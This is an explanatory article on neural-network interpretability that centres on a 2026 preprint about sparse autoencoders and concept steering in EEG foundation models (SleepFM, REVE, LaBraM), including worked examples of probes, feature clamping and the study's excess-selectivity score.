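# Three Regimes of Concept Encoding in Neural Models: Selectively Steerable, Encoded but Entangled, and Non-Encoded

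## What the three regimes distinguish

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have recently trained large neural networks on thousands of hours of EEGs and then adapted them to clinical tasks, such as telling normal recordings from abnormal ones. But EEGs also change with age, so a network trained to detect disease may well represent the patient's age too. This matters to a doctor who relies on the network, because one that fails to separate age from illness will make predictable mistakes. Does the network represent age at all? If so, could someone remove age without harming its representation of disease?

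*Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a May 2026 preprint by Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, distinguishes three regimes. Age is *selectively steerable* if it can be removed from a network without damaging the representation of disease, *encoded but entangled* if removing it also damages that representation, and *non-encoded* if there is no clear sign of it. The researchers examined three EEG networks, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. Age was selectively steerable in the last two of SleepFM's three layers, but entangled with disease in the fourth of LaBraM's twelve.

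### Reading a concept

Each layer of a neural network turns what it receives into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. SleepFM's layers produce 128 numbers for each second of recording. LaBraM's produce 200 and REVE's 512 for each second of each electrode's signal. A layer's activations for all inputs make up its representation, and the encoder is the part of the network that computes them. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number stands for.

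A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as a patient's age group or the tense of a sentence. The labels come from outside the network, in the EEG case from clinical records. Researchers can therefore test only for concepts that someone has labelled, which Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues list as a limitation.

The standard tool for reading a concept is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the individual layers of a network do. A probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. To build one for age, a researcher takes activations for patients of known age and adjusts the weights until adults tend to score high and children low. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might compute age from other information in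 the activations, while a linear probe succeeds only if the activations already hold age in an accessible form.

AUROC is the usual measure of a probe's performance. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe that detects adults gives three adults scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two children 0.6 and 0.2. The adult scores higher in five of the six adult–child pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

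An activation of 128 numbers can also be seen as a point in a space of 128 dimensions. If adults cluster in one region and children in another, the direction from the children to the adults is the concept direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined it through a classifier. Their method would find the direction for striped textures by fitting a flat boundary between the activations for photos of striped objects and those for random photos, then taking the direction perpendicular to that boundary. A cruder method, taught on Northeastern University's *Week 2* course page, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it.

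Suppose a made-up encoder has only two numbers per activation. If adults average (4, 3) and children average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. We can measure how "adult" a new activation such as (2, 1) is by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

### Changing a concept

Steering means altering activations so that a concept becomes stronger, weaker or absent. The simplest form adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activation while the network runs, and a negative multiple weakens the concept. In the made-up encoder, age contributes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the activation (2, 1). Subtracting this contribution leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading on the age direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the activation no longer contains age.

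The effect of this change on the disease reading depends on the direction of disease. If that direction is (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to age, the reading stays at 1. If it is (1, 0), the reading drops from 2 to 0.8, although nobody meant to change it. In this example, age is the target concept and disease is the off-target concept. The first outcome illustrates the *selectively steerable* regime, and the second illustrates the *entangled* regime.

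### Why single neurons seldom match single concepts

Neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare in language models, where a neuron is one number in an activation. If every neuron stood for one concept, removing a concept such as age would be much easier, because one could find its neuron and switch it off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*.

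The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from the idea that networks represent features (roughly, meaningful properties of the input) as directions. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, had suggested this years before, because subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are *almost* at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly, and most neurons will then respond to several features.

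Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They trained one to store five features of differing importance in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

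Rarity matters because overlapping features disturb each other only when they occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, and setting them to zero recovers the features exactly. But if all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no features are present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

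Superposition may not be what makes the neurons of a given EEG network hard to read. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, rotating both by 45° makes each neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to both features, even though the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their own toy results apply to real networks.

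### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f's are their strengths for a given input. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is an SAE feature. In Northeastern University's example, an activation of 768 numbers becomes a list of 16,384 strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training aims to bring the sum close to the original activation while using few nonzero strengths. One common design keeps most strengths at zero by penalizing them. The EEG study uses a stricter design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that a dictionary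 with room for every feature, and pressure to use few at a time, will end up with one entry per meaningful property.

It does to some extent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, and to almost nothing else. For 82% of the features in a random sample, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons.

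An SAE also lets researchers steer a model more precisely. They can clamp a feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value, and then rebuild the activation from the altered sum of features. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge.

Still, the dictionary is an approximation. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Shi and colleagues also report other researchers' finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE feature with a convincing description is therefore a candidate for a concept and needs further testing.

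### Four questions

Those tests check different things: whether a probe can read the concept, whether an intervention can change it, whether an intervention can change it without affecting other concepts, and whether the network uses it for anything. Saying that a network "represents" a concept tends to blur these differences.

Another feature from Claude 3 Sonnet shows the difference between reading a concept in a model and changing the model's behavior with it. The feature became active at a misspelt variable name in Python code, at similar bugs in C and Scheme, and at a division by zero, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues stress that this showed only that the feature responds to bugs, so they clamped it to test whether it also affects the model's output. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for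 correct code. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault.

That feature passed both tests, but many do not. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorted the SAE features of a vision-language model and found that about 20% had a clear meaning but little influence on the output, while about 25% had strong influence but no clear meaning. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) make a related distinction in language models between features that analyse the input and features that affect the output.

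Changing one concept without changing others is harder still. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and fed them to two small language models. The probe for each concept predicted that concept accurately and scored at chance on the others. The researchers then steered the SAE feature that best matched each concept. The target concept changed as intended, but even in the best SAEs several unrelated concepts changed too, which they would have missed if they had measured only the target.

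The EEG study's regimes add this third question. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from statistical presence to a full account of the computation, but no level requires that changing one concept leave others unchanged. A selectively steerable concept passes the first three of the four questions. An entangled concept can be read and changed, but not changed alone, at least by the method in use. A non-encoded concept fails the reading test, so the later tests don't apply.

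Whether a network uses a concept is a separate question from which regime the concept falls in. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information one can decode from a representation and the part of it that later stages use. There is a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. An EEG network could likewise carry a patient's age through every layer without using it for a diagnosis. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) found that 847 of 945 combinations of signal feature, dataset and model passed its test for encoding, and still treated use as a further question. Even a verdict of *selectively steerable* doesn't establish use,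 because Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues scored their interventions by what probes could still decode afterwards, not by whether the network's diagnoses changed.

### What a verdict applies to

A concept's regime depends on the network and the layer as well as the concept. In the EEG study, all three networks had learned to detect abnormality, but it was selectively steerable in the later layers of SleepFM and not steerable in any of the REVE layers that the researchers picked as representative. Age was not consistently steerable across the study either, though sex came close to being non-encoded throughout, since it was weakly encoded in all three networks. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives one reason why the layer matters, which is that the directions for a single concept in two layers of a network can have different effects.

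A concept's regime can depend as much on the method as on the network. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on everything unrelated. In the same language model, with the same sentences and concepts, average selectivity was 0.29 with one type of SAE and 0.84 with another. Whether a concept can be read out also depends on the probe, since a nonlinear probe may detect a concept that a linear one misses. Entanglement, in turn, is relative to the other concepts tested. The EEG study used abnormality as the only off-target concept for age, so its LaBraM result shows only that, in layer 4, with this SAE and this way of choosing features to clamp, the researchers could not remove age without also damaging abnormality.

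## How the EEG study steers a concept

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues alter an encoder's activation for an EEG recording in a way that should weaken a concept such as age. They first fine-tune the encoder, freeze it, and train an SAE on its activations. They then find the SAE features that align with the concept and overwrite the strengths of those features. The choices made at each step can affect what they conclude about a concept.

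The study seems to have no peer-reviewed version yet. In September, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026), who include Lehn-Schiøler, still cited it as a preprint in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*. The procedure and figures below come from the preprint's second version, dated 15 May 2026. A third version has one more author, Andreas Brink-Kjær, according to *Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret EEG foundation models* on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

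### The recordings

The researchers used clinical EEGs recorded with a device made by BrainCapture, a Danish company that employs Lehn-Schiøler. The dataset covers 3,036 adults and children, recorded with 27 leads for an average of 33.8 minutes. Of the recordings, 917 (30.2%) are abnormal, and 76.4% of those contain epileptiform discharges, which are brief, sharp waveforms associated with epilepsy.

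Before feeding the recordings to a network, the researchers filter out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 70 Hz, along with the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity. They then cut each recording into non-overlapping 60-second windows, about 33 per recording on average, for a total of roughly 100,000.

The training set has 80% of the people, the validation set 10% and the test set 10%, and all of a person's windows go into the same set. If one person's windows appeared in both training and test, a probe could predict that person's age from quirks of their EEG rather than from signs of age. Splitting by person prevents this. The test set is smaller than its roughly 10,000 windows suggest, because they come from only about 300 people, of whom perhaps 90 have abnormal recordings.

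### The three encoders

SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. They differ in size and in their pretraining, a first round of training on large amounts of unlabelled data.

| | SleepFM | REVE | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per activation | 128 | 512 | 200 |
| Layers | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| Pretraining data | 585,000 hours of sleep recordings | 60,000 hours of EEG | 2,500 hours of EEG |
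| Pretraining task | Match signals from different sensors | Reconstruct hidden pieces of signal | Predict the spectrum of hidden pieces |
| Activations per 60-second window | 60 | 1,254 | 1,140 |

SleepFM was trained on overnight recordings from sleep laboratories, which cover the heart, muscles and breathing as well as the brain. It learned to produce similar activations for these signals when they came from the same recording and different activations when they didn't. REVE and LaBraM were trained on EEG alone. In *REVE*, El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025) pretrained their network on recordings from 25,000 people and designed it to work with any arrangement of electrodes.

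Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues write that SleepFM takes one-second pieces of signal as input, but Thapa and colleagues, some of whom built the original SleepFM, write that it used five-second pieces. The EEG study may therefore have used a modified version of the published network.

The researchers next fine-tuned all three encoders to tell normal from abnormal recordings. They added a final layer that outputs a single score, trained that layer alone for two or three passes through the data, and then trained the whole network at a tenth of the learning rate. On people held out from training, SleepFM reached an AUROC of 0.954, REVE 0.944 and LaBraM 0.939. The encoders' weights stayed fixed in all later steps.

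Fine-tuning forces each network to represent abnormality, so a probe is expected to find it afterwards. The networks were not trained to predict age, sex or medication. If a probe can read these, either the information survived from pretraining or it helped the network predict abnormality. The verdicts describe the fine-tuned networks and might be different before fine-tuning.

### Rewriting activations as features

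The researchers then collect a layer's activations for the training windows and train an SAE on them. The SAE takes in an activation **a** and produces a list of feature strengths **z**, from which it rebuilds an approximate activation **â**:

**z** = TopK( W_enc (**a** − **μ**)/**σ**, k )

**â** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The first line begins by standardizing the activation. It subtracts **μ** and divides by **σ**, the average and standard deviation of each number in the activation over the training set, which puts all the numbers on the same scale. The learned weights W_enc then turn the d standardized numbers into N scores, one for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the sum of features from earlier, where W_dec contains the N feature directions, each of length 1, and **b**_dec is the constant.

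Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared error of the reconstruction. If a feature stays at zero for 500 training steps, the procedure resets it so that it might still become useful.

A single number, the expansion ratio E, sets both the size of the dictionary and the number of active features:

N = dE and k = 8E

SleepFM has d = 128, so at E = 8 its dictionary has 128 × 8 = 1,024 features, of which 8 × 8 = 64, or one in sixteen, are active at a time. Doubling E doubles both numbers, so the active share stays at 8/d. The researchers can therefore compare dictionaries of different sizes for one encoder without also changing how sparse they are.

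Encoders are harder to compare with each other because d differs. The active share is 6.25% in SleepFM, 4% in LaBraM and about 1.6% in REVE. The same E also gives dictionaries of very different sizes, since REVE has 512 features at E = 1 and SleepFM has that many only at E = 4. The researchers tried seven values of E, from 1 to 64, at each of the 37 layers across the three networks, for a total of 259 combinations.

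An SAE that loses important information would be a poor tool for steering. To check for this, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well normal and abnormal recordings could still be told apart. The AUROC fell by at most 0.005 in SleepFM, 0.006 in REVE and 0.017 in LaBraM. In SleepFM, in REVE and from LaBraM's fourth layer onward, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

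Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues describe this check in two ways. In their main text, the fine-tuned network's final layer does the classifying, but in their captions a separately trained linear probe does. Using the final layer would be better evidence that the network itself still works, because a new probe can succeed even where the final layer would fail.

Either way, the check covers only abnormality. An SAE could lose much of what a layer contains about age, sex or medication and still pass. The probes for all concepts use activations that the SAE has rebuilt, so a concept could look weak because the SAE dropped it, even though the encoder represents it well.

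### Finding the concept

The study tests five concepts: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each one, the researchers fit a logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its score into a probability, to labelled activations. They then scale the probe's weights to length 1 to get the concept direction, **v**.

They also compute a TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score. For this, they train a second linear probe on the SAE's feature strengths instead of the original activation. The TCAV score is the share of examples with the concept that this probe scores above zero. If 170 of 200 abnormal examples score above zero, the TCAV score for abnormality is 170/200 = 0.85.

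The EEG study uses TCAV more loosely than Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who introduced the method. They measured whether moving an activation slightly along the concept direction would raise the network's score for a class, for instance whether more stripes would make a network more confident that a photo shows a zebra. The EEG version leaves the network's prediction out of the calculation, so a high score shows that the SAE features contain the concept but not that the network relies on it.

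A probe with a thousand inputs can find apparent patterns even in random labels, so the researchers compare the real score with those of 50 random-label controls. By the usual counting rule, a score that beats all 50 has a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05.

The researchers also test whether each SAE feature is more active when the concept is present. With 1,024 features and a 5% threshold, about 51 would pass by chance alone, so they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the passing features below 5%. They call the features that pass *concept-enriched*.

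An enriched feature may not represent the concept. Abnormal and normal recordings differ in many ways, including how much slow activity they contain, and a feature could respond to any of these differences. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found a similar problem when they trained TopK SAEs on REVE and two other networks. They removed the alpha rhythm (8–12 Hz) from EEG recordings and measured how much the SAE feature activations changed. For comparison, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz.

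At first, removing alpha had 7.33 times the effect of removing the other band. This ratio alone doesn't show that some of the features represent alpha, because alpha is much stronger in these recordings and removing it changes the signal more. When Cao and colleagues made the two changes equally large, the ratio fell to 1.42. They also tested the features that had responded most selectively to alpha on unaltered recordings. The average correlation between these features and alpha power was −0.073, so the features did not simply track alpha power.

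### Sorting the features and choosing the settings

The researchers also sort the SAE features into three classes. A feature is *separable* if it goes with one concept, *entangled* if it goes with several, and *dead* if it is inactive or uninformative. Thapa and colleagues use more explicit rules for SleepFM-2, the successor to SleepFM. A separable feature matches exactly one domain of concepts, an entangled feature matches two or more, and a dead feature is inactive. Active features that match no concept form a fourth class.

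In the EEG study, this sorting determines which layer and dictionary size the researchers treat as best. For each combination, they calculate

share of separable features − share of dead features

and pick the combination with the highest result, considering only layers where the target concepts have significant TCAV scores.

The formula has no separate penalty for entangled features. A dictionary with 50% separable, 30% entangled and 20% dead features scores 0.30, while one with 45%, 50% and 5% scores 0.40, even though half of its features are entangled.

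Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues report that this procedure selects E = 8 across the three encoders. The results for REVE and SleepFM support this, with E = 8 best at 15 of 22 layers and two of three layers, respectively. The evidence from LaBraM is much weaker, because E = 8 was best at only three of twelve layers, the same number as E = 1 and E = 2. For the steering experiments, the researchers kept the chosen E and tried several layers.

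These classes of features are different from the three regimes of concepts, although "entangled" appears in both. The researchers classify features, which are entries in the SAE's dictionary, by observing which labels they are active for. The regime of a concept such as age depends on what happens when someone intervenes.

A concept can be entangled even if none of the dictionary's features are. For example, a dictionary could have 20 features that are active only for adults and 20 that are active only for abnormal recordings, so that every feature is separable. If the directions of the age features overlap with those of the abnormality features, overwriting the age features will also change the abnormality reading, which makes age an entangled concept. A dictionary can also have many dead features at a layer where every concept is easy to read, so dead features don't imply non-encoded concepts.

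Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that "separability does not guarantee selectivity" and that clamping a feature that looks pure can still collapse the whole representation. They suggest that future work could choose the settings by how well steering works.

### Clamping the features

Steering needs the concept direction, the SAE, and a target group of recordings that the altered activation should resemble. For example, to make an abnormal recording look normal, the researchers use the normal recordings as the target.

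The EEG study first ranks the SAE features by how closely their directions align with the concept direction, **v**. The alignment of feature i is |**v** · **w**ᵢ|, where **w**ᵢ is the feature's direction and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An alignment of 1 means the two directions lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. Because of the absolute value, a feature that points directly away from the concept ranks as high as one that points directly toward it.

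This ranking assumes both directions use the same coordinates. The SAE learns to reconstruct standardized activations, but Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues don't state whether they also standardize the activations before fitting the concept direction. If they don't, the activation dimensions that vary most could distort the ranking.

Next, the researchers average each feature's strength over the target group. They then choose a fraction f and replace the strengths of the top f of the ranked features with these averages, leaving the others unchanged. Finally, they use the SAE's second equation to turn the altered strengths back into an activation.

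The made-up encoder from earlier shows how this works. Its activation was (2, 1), the age direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the disease direction was (0.8, −0.6), so the readings were 2 for age and 1 for disease. Suppose that its SAE has a constant of zero and four features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength for this recording | Alignment with age | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 1st |
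| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 | 4th |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 3rd |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 2nd |

The strengths rebuild the activation exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). Suppose the recording comes from an adult and the target group is children, for whom feature 1 has an average strength of 0.5. At f = 25%, only feature 1 changes, from 2 to 0.5. The new activation is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.1, −0.2). Its age reading falls from 2 to 0.66 − 0.16 = 0.5, and its disease reading is unchanged at 0.88 + 0.12 = 1.

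At f = 50%, feature 4 changes too. If its average among children is 0.2, the activation becomes (1.1, 0). The disease reading drops to 0.88 because feature 4 overlaps with the disease direction as well as the age direction. The age reading rises slightly, to 0.66, so clamping more features doesn't always remove more of the concept.

At f = 100%, every strength equals the target group's average, so all clamped recordings have the same activation and can no longer be distinguished by age, disease or any other concept. Because clamping enough features removes any concept, the study tests whether the target disappears well before the off-target concept does. The researchers fit one linear probe for each of the two concepts on unclamped reconstructions, keep both probes fixed, and track their AUROCs as f grows. They summarize the result with the excess selectivity score.

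Clamping also produces combinations of features that the SAE never would. In SleepFM at E = 8, only 64 features are active at a time, so most of the features that the researchers overwrite start at zero. Clamping sets them to their averages over the target group, which are usually nonzero because even a feature that is active in only some recordings has a nonzero average. The altered activation can then have many more than 64 active features, most of them weak. The researchers trained the probes on reconstructions with exactly 64 active features, so the probes may be less reliable on these altered activations.

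### Translating the result into brain rhythms

A doctor can learn little from a list of 128 altered numbers, so the researchers train a spectral decoder, a small neural network that estimates the frequencies in the original signal from an activation. One can describe a second of EEG as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). The decoder estimates both for 64 frequency bins from 0 to 64 Hz. It outputs the phase as a cosine and a sine rather than an angle, because 359° and 1° are almost the same phase but very different numbers.

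The decoder recovers amplitude fairly well. Its R², the share of variation it accounts for, is 0.816 for SleepFM, 0.783 for REVE and 0.772 for LaBraM. *BrainCodes* (2026) independently supports this with a simpler method, using linear regressions to estimate EEG rhythms from frozen networks. In people whose data weren't used in the fitting, the R² for alpha was 0.706 with REVE and 0.645 with LaBraM. The average R² for oscillatory power was much lower, at 0.397 and 0.361. These four figures were calculated after removing the spectrum's smooth background, so they aren't directly comparable with the spectral decoder's R².

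The method failed on phase in all three encoders. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true phase was at most 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues think this is because pretraining makes the networks insensitive to exact timing.

The networks may still keep information other than amplitude. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared real EEGs with artificial copies that had scrambled phases, and found that REVE and LaBraM clearly distinguished the two. The two results probably differ because a wave's phase depends on where the one-second piece begins. Starting it 50 milliseconds later shifts a 10 Hz wave by half a cycle but doesn't change the signal's shape. A network could therefore keep information about shape and still give the decoder too little to recover the phase.

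The study's worked example uses layer 2 of SleepFM at E = 8 and steers an abnormal adult EEG toward normal. Before the intervention, the decoded spectrum has too much power in the slow delta (below 4 Hz) and theta (4–8 Hz) bands and a weak alpha peak, a familiar pattern in abnormal EEGs. Clamping the 104 features that align best with abnormality, about 10% of the dictionary, reduces the slow activity and begins to restore the alpha peak. Clamping 164 features, or 16%, brings the spectrum within the range for the normal average throughout 0.5–45 Hz.

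Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call this "physical proof" of targeted manipulation, which is too strong. They replaced the features' strengths with averages from normal recordings, so the spectrum was bound to move toward normal as they clamped more features. The interesting part is that 16% of the features were enough. But they show only one case and no spectrum for 164 randomly chosen features, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed.

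The lack of phase also limits what the decoder can show about abnormality in this dataset. Over three quarters of the abnormal recordings contain epileptiform discharges, which doctors recognize mainly by their shape. Amplitudes alone don't determine that shape, so a recording's decoded spectrum could be normal even though its activation still contains signs of epilepsy.

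## How two scores sort concepts into three regimes

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use two scores to sort concepts into the three regimes. AUROC₀ measures how well a probe detects the target concept before any clamping. Excess selectivity measures how much more the clamping damages the target than the off-target concept, compared with clamping features in a random order.

### The two scores

AUROC₀ is the AUROC of a linear probe on activations that the SAE has rebuilt with every feature at its original strength. The zero is the value of f, the fraction of the SAE's features that the researchers clamp.

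The second score depends on how the target and off-target AUROCs change as f grows from 0 to 1. Plotting both against f gives two curves, and Δ is the area between them:

Δ = ∫₀¹ [ AUROC_off-target(f) − AUROC_target(f) ] df

Since f covers a range of length 1, Δ is also the average gap between the curves. A Δ of 0.2 means the off-target AUROC was on average 0.2 higher than the target AUROC. If the off-target AUROC never rises and the target AUROC never drops below 0.5, Δ can't exceed the starting off-target AUROC minus 0.5. For example, if the off-target AUROC starts at 0.9, Δ can be at most 0.4.

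Δ can be large even if the ranking of features is useless, because one probe may be more fragile than the other or may start from a lower AUROC. The researchers therefore also clamp the features in random orders and average the resulting values of Δ. Excess selectivity is the difference:

excess selectivity = Δ(ranked order) − average Δ(random orders)

### The decision rule

The two scores lead to one of three verdicts. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues name these differently in their results and in their abstract.

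| AUROC₀ | Excess selectivity | Name in the results | Name in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Encoded and steerable | Selectively steerable |
| High | Near zero | Encoded but not steerable | Encoded but entangled |
| Below 0.7 | Not part of the rule | Weakly encoded | Non-encoded |

The names in the results are more accurate than those in the title. A probe with an AUROC₀ of 0.65 does better than guessing, so the concept is weakly encoded, and a score below 0.7 doesn't show that a concept is absent. "Not steerable" is also a weaker claim than "entangled", because steering can fail without entanglement.

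The rule has no cutoff for "high" excess selectivity. In their methods section, the researchers write that any value above zero indicates a selective intervention, but in their results they require a high value. They also describe "moderate selectivity", in which the target falls faster than it would under random clamping but the off-target concept also falls. They call this partial entanglement but do not include it among the three regimes. A concept with an excess selectivity of 0.03 could therefore count as selective, partly entangled or not steerable.

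### A worked example

Suppose someone steers age, with disease as the off-target concept, and measures both AUROCs at five values of f. The table gives invented results for three encoders. For simplicity, clamping in random order gives the same two curves for all three.

| Case | Concept | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.75 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | Age | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
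| | Disease | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both collapse | Age | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Disease | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither moves until late | Age | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| | Disease | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Random order | Age | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| | Disease | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The trapezoid rule estimates the area between two curves from a few points. It splits the range into strips and multiplies the width of each strip by the average of the gaps at its two edges. In the steerable case, the gaps are 0, 0.28, 0.35, 0.25 and 0, and each strip is 0.25 wide:

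- 0.25 × (0 + 0.28)/2 = 0.035
- 0.25 × (0.28 + 0.35)/2 = 0.07875
- 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.25)/2 = 0.075
- 0.25 × (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.03125

The strips add up to Δ = 0.22. The random order has gaps of 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, which give 0.005, so excess selectivity is 0.22 − 0.005 = 0.215.

When both concepts collapse, the only gap is 0.02, at f = 0.25, so Δ is 0.005 and excess selectivity is exactly zero. When neither concept moves until late, the only gap is 0.01, so Δ is 0.0025 and excess selectivity is −0.0025. The rule classifies both cases as encoded but not steerable.

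But neither of these interventions would let a doctor remove age from the network and keep the diagnosis. In the first encoder, clamping a quarter of the features makes both disease and age nearly unreadable. In the second, clamping half of them hardly affects how well either can be read, perhaps because so many features carry age that the rest still reveal it.

We can tell the cases apart by splitting the score in two. The area under a single curve is that concept's average AUROC over the whole range of f. Subtracting the average for the ranked order from the average for random orders gives the extra damage that the ranking does to that concept. Excess selectivity is the extra damage to the target minus the extra damage to the off-target concept:

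| Case | Extra damage to age | Extra damage to disease | Excess selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 0.795 − 0.575 = 0.220 | 0.800 − 0.795 = 0.005 | 0.215 |
| Both collapse | 0.795 − 0.575 = 0.220 | 0.800 − 0.580 = 0.220 | 0 |
| Neither moves until late | 0.795 − 0.8175 = −0.0225 | 0.800 − 0.820 = −0.020 | −0.0025 |

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for language models, is a precedent for keeping the two parts separate. It tests whether a method can change one attribute of something, such as the continent a city is in, without changing its other attributes. Its "Cause" score measures whether the intended attribute changes, and its "Iso" score measures whether the others stay the same. The benchmark then averages the two scores. The average alone brings back the problem because, with equal weights, a method that changes everything and a method that changes nothing both score one half.

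Δ also averages over values of f that nobody would use in practice, so it can be low even when some value of f works well. Suppose the target drops to 0.5 once 2% of the features are clamped, while the off-target concept stays at 0.9 until 10% are clamped and then also drops to 0.5. Clamping 5% would remove the target and leave the off-target concept intact. Yet Δ would be only 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032, because the curves differ only between 2% and 10%.

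### Why a weak concept needs the baseline

Suppose age is weakly encoded, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 at the same five values of f. Disease follows the same curve as in the steerable case. The gaps are 0.32, 0.33, 0.33, 0.25 and 0, so Δ is about 0.27, higher than the steerable concept's 0.22.

Most of this does not come from steering, since the gap was already 0.32 before any clamping. Under random clamping, age might go from 0.58 to 0.57, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. Combined with the random curve for disease from the table, these values give a Δ of 0.25. Subtracting it leaves an excess selectivity of about 0.02.

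A weak concept has little room to score higher on excess selectivity. In this example, its average AUROC is 0.55 under random clamping and can't fall below 0.50 unless the probe ranks people backwards. Ranked clamping can therefore lower it by at most 0.05 more than random clamping does, compared with 0.295 for a concept that starts at 0.90. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues describe AUROC₀ as setting the headroom for the intervention. Low excess selectivity tells us little when there was little to remove, so the rule uses AUROC₀ to set weak concepts aside.

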